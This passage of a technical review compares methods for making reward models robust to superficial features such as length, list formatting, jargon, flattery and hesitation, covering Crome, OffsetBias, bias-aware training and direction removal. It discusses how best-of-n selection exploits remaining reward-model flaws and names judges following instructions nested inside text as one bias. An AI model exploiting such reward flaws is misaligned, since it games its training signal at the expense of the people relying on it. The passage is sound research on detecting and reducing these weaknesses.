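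However, a reward model could fit the neutral pairs by learning a much narrower rule. It might give equal scores to answers unrelated to the question but still favour lists among relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues tested a different kind of neutral pair, in which both answers address the question. They had a language model rewrite the worse answer to match the better one's content while keeping the worse answer's style, and labelled the two a tie. These pairs gave the best average on reWordBench, while the unrelated-question pairs gave the best average on RewardBench. This fits the concern about a narrow rule, although the rewritten answers did not always match the better ones in content.

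Srivastava and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised version of the method, the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. This suggests how training could cope with features that nobody listed. But the proof assumes that changing a relevant attribute never changes an irrelevant one. The method includes neutral pairs partly because this assumption fails in practice.

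### How much more robust Crome is

Crome's training data included none of reWordBench's alterations, so all of them were held out. Bias families were not rotated in and out of training, since a method that uses no bias data has none to rotate. Wu and colleagues had not released reWordBench, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper with 23 alterations. Their figures are therefore not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

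Each model has two versions. One compares two responses in a single input, like a judge, and the other scores each response separately. The table shows results for the separate-scoring version, built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds mismatched questions and answers to the training data.

| Training method | Ordinary preference data | RewardBench | reWordBench | Gap between the two benchmarks |
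|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6% | 79.1% | 61.5% | 17.7 |
| RRM | 74.8% | 83.5% | 65.7% | 17.8 |
| Crome | 74.0% | 85.5% | 69.8% | 15.7 |

Crome scored 8.3 points higher than ordinary training on the altered pairs and 6.3 points higher on the original ones, so the drop in accuracy from original to altered pairs shrank by only 2 points. This comparison is rough because the two benchmarks average their parts differently. Even so, most of Crome's advantage on the altered pairs seems to come from being a better reward model in general rather than from losing less accuracy when the text changes. Wu and colleagues' penalty, by contrast, made the drop much smaller but reduced accuracy on the original pairs.

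RRM is a fairer comparison for Crome than the ordinary model, because RRM and Crome had training sets of similar size. Crome's was about 3.5 times the size of the original preference data, which was all the ordinary model had. Crome beats RRM by 4.1 points on the altered pairs.

Some of this lead may come from what Gemini has learned about answer quality. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini with the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the pairwise version's lead over RRM on reWordBench fell from 8.0 points to 3.2. The pairwise version still beat the baselines on 18 of the 23 alterations, compared with 21 when Gemini wrote the pairs. The method seems to help even with a weaker model, but a rotation should use the same rewriting model for every method it compares.

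Srivastava and colleagues compared different choices of neutral pairs on the test benchmarks, which could also have inflated the results. The version they chose did not score best on reWordBench, so this probably did not inflate that score, but it may have inflated the RewardBench score.

In another, more demanding experiment, a language model wrote several responses to each harmful request, and the pairwise version of each reward model chose one. The table shows how often the chosen response was harmful.

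| Responses to choose from | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

Choosing from more responses led to more harmful selections with all three reward models. Crome slowed the increase but did not stop it, so Crome still had flaws that selection could exploit. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how well the method would handle irrelevant features very different from those its training pairs cover.

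### OffsetBias: training on errors

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) identified six biases in judges and built a dataset of 8,504 training pairs to counter them. They first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that showed a given bias, but it had trouble making them difficult enough. Asking for specific kinds of error, such as a false fact or a missing part, worked better. They also had GPT-4 answer a slightly different question from the one the user asked, which produced polished but off-topic answers. The final data therefore came from prompts that targeted errors rather than biases.

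Park and colleagues trained a model on these pairs and some of the data originally used to train FsfairX, an existing reward model. They then merged the two models' weights and tested the result on 80 handmade pairs.

| Bias | Test pairs | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 17 | 7 | 14 |
| Concreteness (specific details and citations) | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Empty reference (inventing a text that the user forgot to attach) | 13 | 7 | 6 |
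| Content continuation (continuing a text instead of following the instruction) | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Nested instruction (following an instruction inside the text) | 12 | 7 | 10 |
| Familiar knowledge (giving a well-known fact that does not fit the question) | 12 | 11 | 7 |

The total rose from 57 to 62 correct, but the length set alone gained seven, and the familiar knowledge set lost four. The sets are small, so only the length result is very persuasive. The biases also weren't fully held out, because Park and colleagues had identified all six before they designed the data.

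They offer two explanations for the improvements. Training on errors may have taught the model to detect errors, or training on bad answers mostly written by GPT-4 may have taught it to penalize GPT-4's style. Detecting errors should help with many unfamiliar biases, whereas penalizing GPT-4's style should help only with biases towards features that GPT-4 tends to produce, such as long answers, and could lower the scores of good answers in the same style. Park and colleagues warn that a set of counterexamples introduces a bias in the opposite direction.

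Formatting was not one of the six biases, so the formatting experiment described earlier was closer to a real held-out test of OffsetBias. In that experiment, the preference for bold text fell while the preference for lists rose.

### OffsetBias on a different set of biases

In a larger test, Zhou and colleagues trained reward models on ordinary preference data, on ordinary data plus OffsetBias, and on their own bias-aware data, then tested all of them on JudgeBiasBench. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is a rough estimate, calculated from the other three, of how many of the model's original mistakes disappeared after the biases were injected.

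| Training data and loss | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy with biases injected | Bias sensitivity rate | Original mistakes that disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, pairwise | 77.0% | 56.9% | 33.3% | 24% |
| OffsetBias, pairwise | 77.4% | 60.9% | 29.6% | 28% |
| Bias-aware, pairwise | 75.9% | 77.7% | 14.4% | 53% |
| Bias-aware, contrastive | 75.5% | 80.5% | 12.2% | 58% |

OffsetBias, which was built for other purposes, lowered the sensitivity rate by 3.7 points, about a fifth of the 18.9-point drop from training on the tested biases with the same loss. OffsetBias had a similar effect on Llama-3.1-8B, lowering the rate from 31.2% to 27.7%.

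Even the 3.7 points may not reflect transfer to new biases, because the bias lists in JudgeBiasBench and OffsetBias overlap. Of the nine JudgeBiasBench biases that apply to reward models, length and concreteness are also in OffsetBias. Authority overlaps too, since OffsetBias counts citations as a form of concreteness. The other six (beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, gender and race) have no counterpart in OffsetBias.

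The three overlapping biases account for 1,033 of the 3,004 test pairs. If OffsetBias had no effect on the other six, a reduction of about 11 points in these three would produce the overall change. Such a reduction is plausible given how much OffsetBias improved FsfairX on length, so the overall rate is compatible with no transfer to unfamiliar biases. Separate rates for the six would show whether there was any transfer, without further training.

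The comparison may also be unfair to OffsetBias because its dataset is fairly small, whereas the bias-aware training used as many biased rejected responses as original ones.

The bias-aware models did better with the biases injected than without them, probably because they had learned to treat the features as signs of a bad answer. Both datasets put superficially attractive features in the worse response, but only the bias-aware data deliberately emphasised the features that JudgeBiasBench tests. With the pairwise loss, the bias-aware model was 1.8 points more accurate on the injected pairs than on the originals. With the contrastive loss, which gave the best sensitivity rate, the difference was 5.0 points, the strongest sign that a model was penalising the features.

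The last column of the table supports the same conclusion. Under ordinary training, injecting a bias corrected about a quarter of the model's mistakes, possibly because any rewrite changes some close verdicts. Under bias-aware training, it corrected more than half. With OffsetBias, the share was close to that under ordinary training, so its smaller reduction in sensitivity may be more genuine.

### Corrections tested on their own bias

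Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models to counter each of five biases. They started with preference pairs in which neither response had the feature the bias favors, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response. That response was already worse, so the new pairs train the model not to prefer a worse answer just because it contains jargon. But jargon appears only in the rejected response, so the model can also learn to penalize jargon itself.

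The main results compare each fine-tuned model with the original on the bias that fine-tuning targeted, so no bias family was held out. Even on the targeted biases, the method did not always work. Disagreement with the human majority fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection. The original reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often. Training them to choose such answers even less moved them further from human preferences. These two biases would make poor held-out families for this method because it fails on them even with direct training.

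The researchers also trained against several biases together. This improved the results for length, jargon and vagueness without lowering general quality, but it does not show whether training against one bias reduces another. Testing each single-bias model on the other four biases would give 20 off-target results without new training. These could show, for example, whether training a model to mark down jargon also makes it score vague answers higher.

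All of the starting models had already been trained on the Skywork preference data, which includes relevant examples from OffsetBias. That may be one reason the length correction had so little left to improve.

### Biases that one direction can remove

Fein and colleagues likewise tested each correction on the bias it was built from, sometimes with new kinds of questions. Their method removes a direction from the reward model's internal representation. It worked on length, position and expressions of uncertainty, but not on sycophancy or sensitivity to a particular language model's style.

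In the uncertainty experiment, an example of a successful correction, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. A good reward model should prefer correct answers without this phrase and wrong answers with it. Before the correction, all five models preferred wrong answers without it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the phrase was added to the correct answer. After the correction, each model tended to prefer answers without the phrase on questions it had ranked correctly and answers with it on questions it had ranked wrongly. The correction had removed a general penalty for hesitation and left a preference that depended on whether the model could answer the question.

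Fein and colleagues call the biases that respond to this treatment "low-complexity" and the others "high-complexity". The labels mainly reflect how each bias responded to the correction, although a separate analysis of the models' representations supports the distinction. They are therefore of limited help with an unknown bias, because a team would need examples of it to classify it. The labels do matter for choosing folds. A rotation over length, position and uncertainty could make a simple method look very general, while one that included sycophancy and model style would probably show its limits.

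The length bias is reversed in newer reward models, which already scored padded correct answers too low, so lowering those scores further would make the bias worse. A team that measured only the drop in preference for long answers would count this as an improvement. When scoring a fold, it should instead measure how far the model's preference is from neutral, or from human preferences where people reasonably favour the feature. Fein and colleagues' correction narrowed the length gap in both older and newer models because it removes the length direction whether the model rewards or penalises length. A fixed penalty on length would help only the older models.

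This kind of correction would also be unusually cheap to test on other biases. Suppose the reward model computes its score as $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is its representation of a response, and adding flattery changes that representation by $\mathbf{d}$. Flattery then adds $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{d}$ to the score. After the team removes the length direction $\mathbf{p}$ at full strength, it adds

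$$\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{d} - (\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p})(\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{d}).$$

The second term is the off-target change, which is zero if flattery does not move the representation along the length direction. Suppose flattery originally adds 1 point and $\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{p}$ is 2. If $\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{d}$ is 0.3, the correction reduces the effect of flattery to 0.4 points, but if $\mathbf{p}^\top \mathbf{d}$ is −0.3, the correction increases the effect to 1.6 points. A correction for length could therefore reduce or worsen a flattery bias, depending on how the model represents length and flattery.

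A team could calculate this for every pair of biases by running the reward model once on each set of counterfactual pairs. The pairs would need to match in length. For five families, this would give all 20 off-target changes without training any new reward models.
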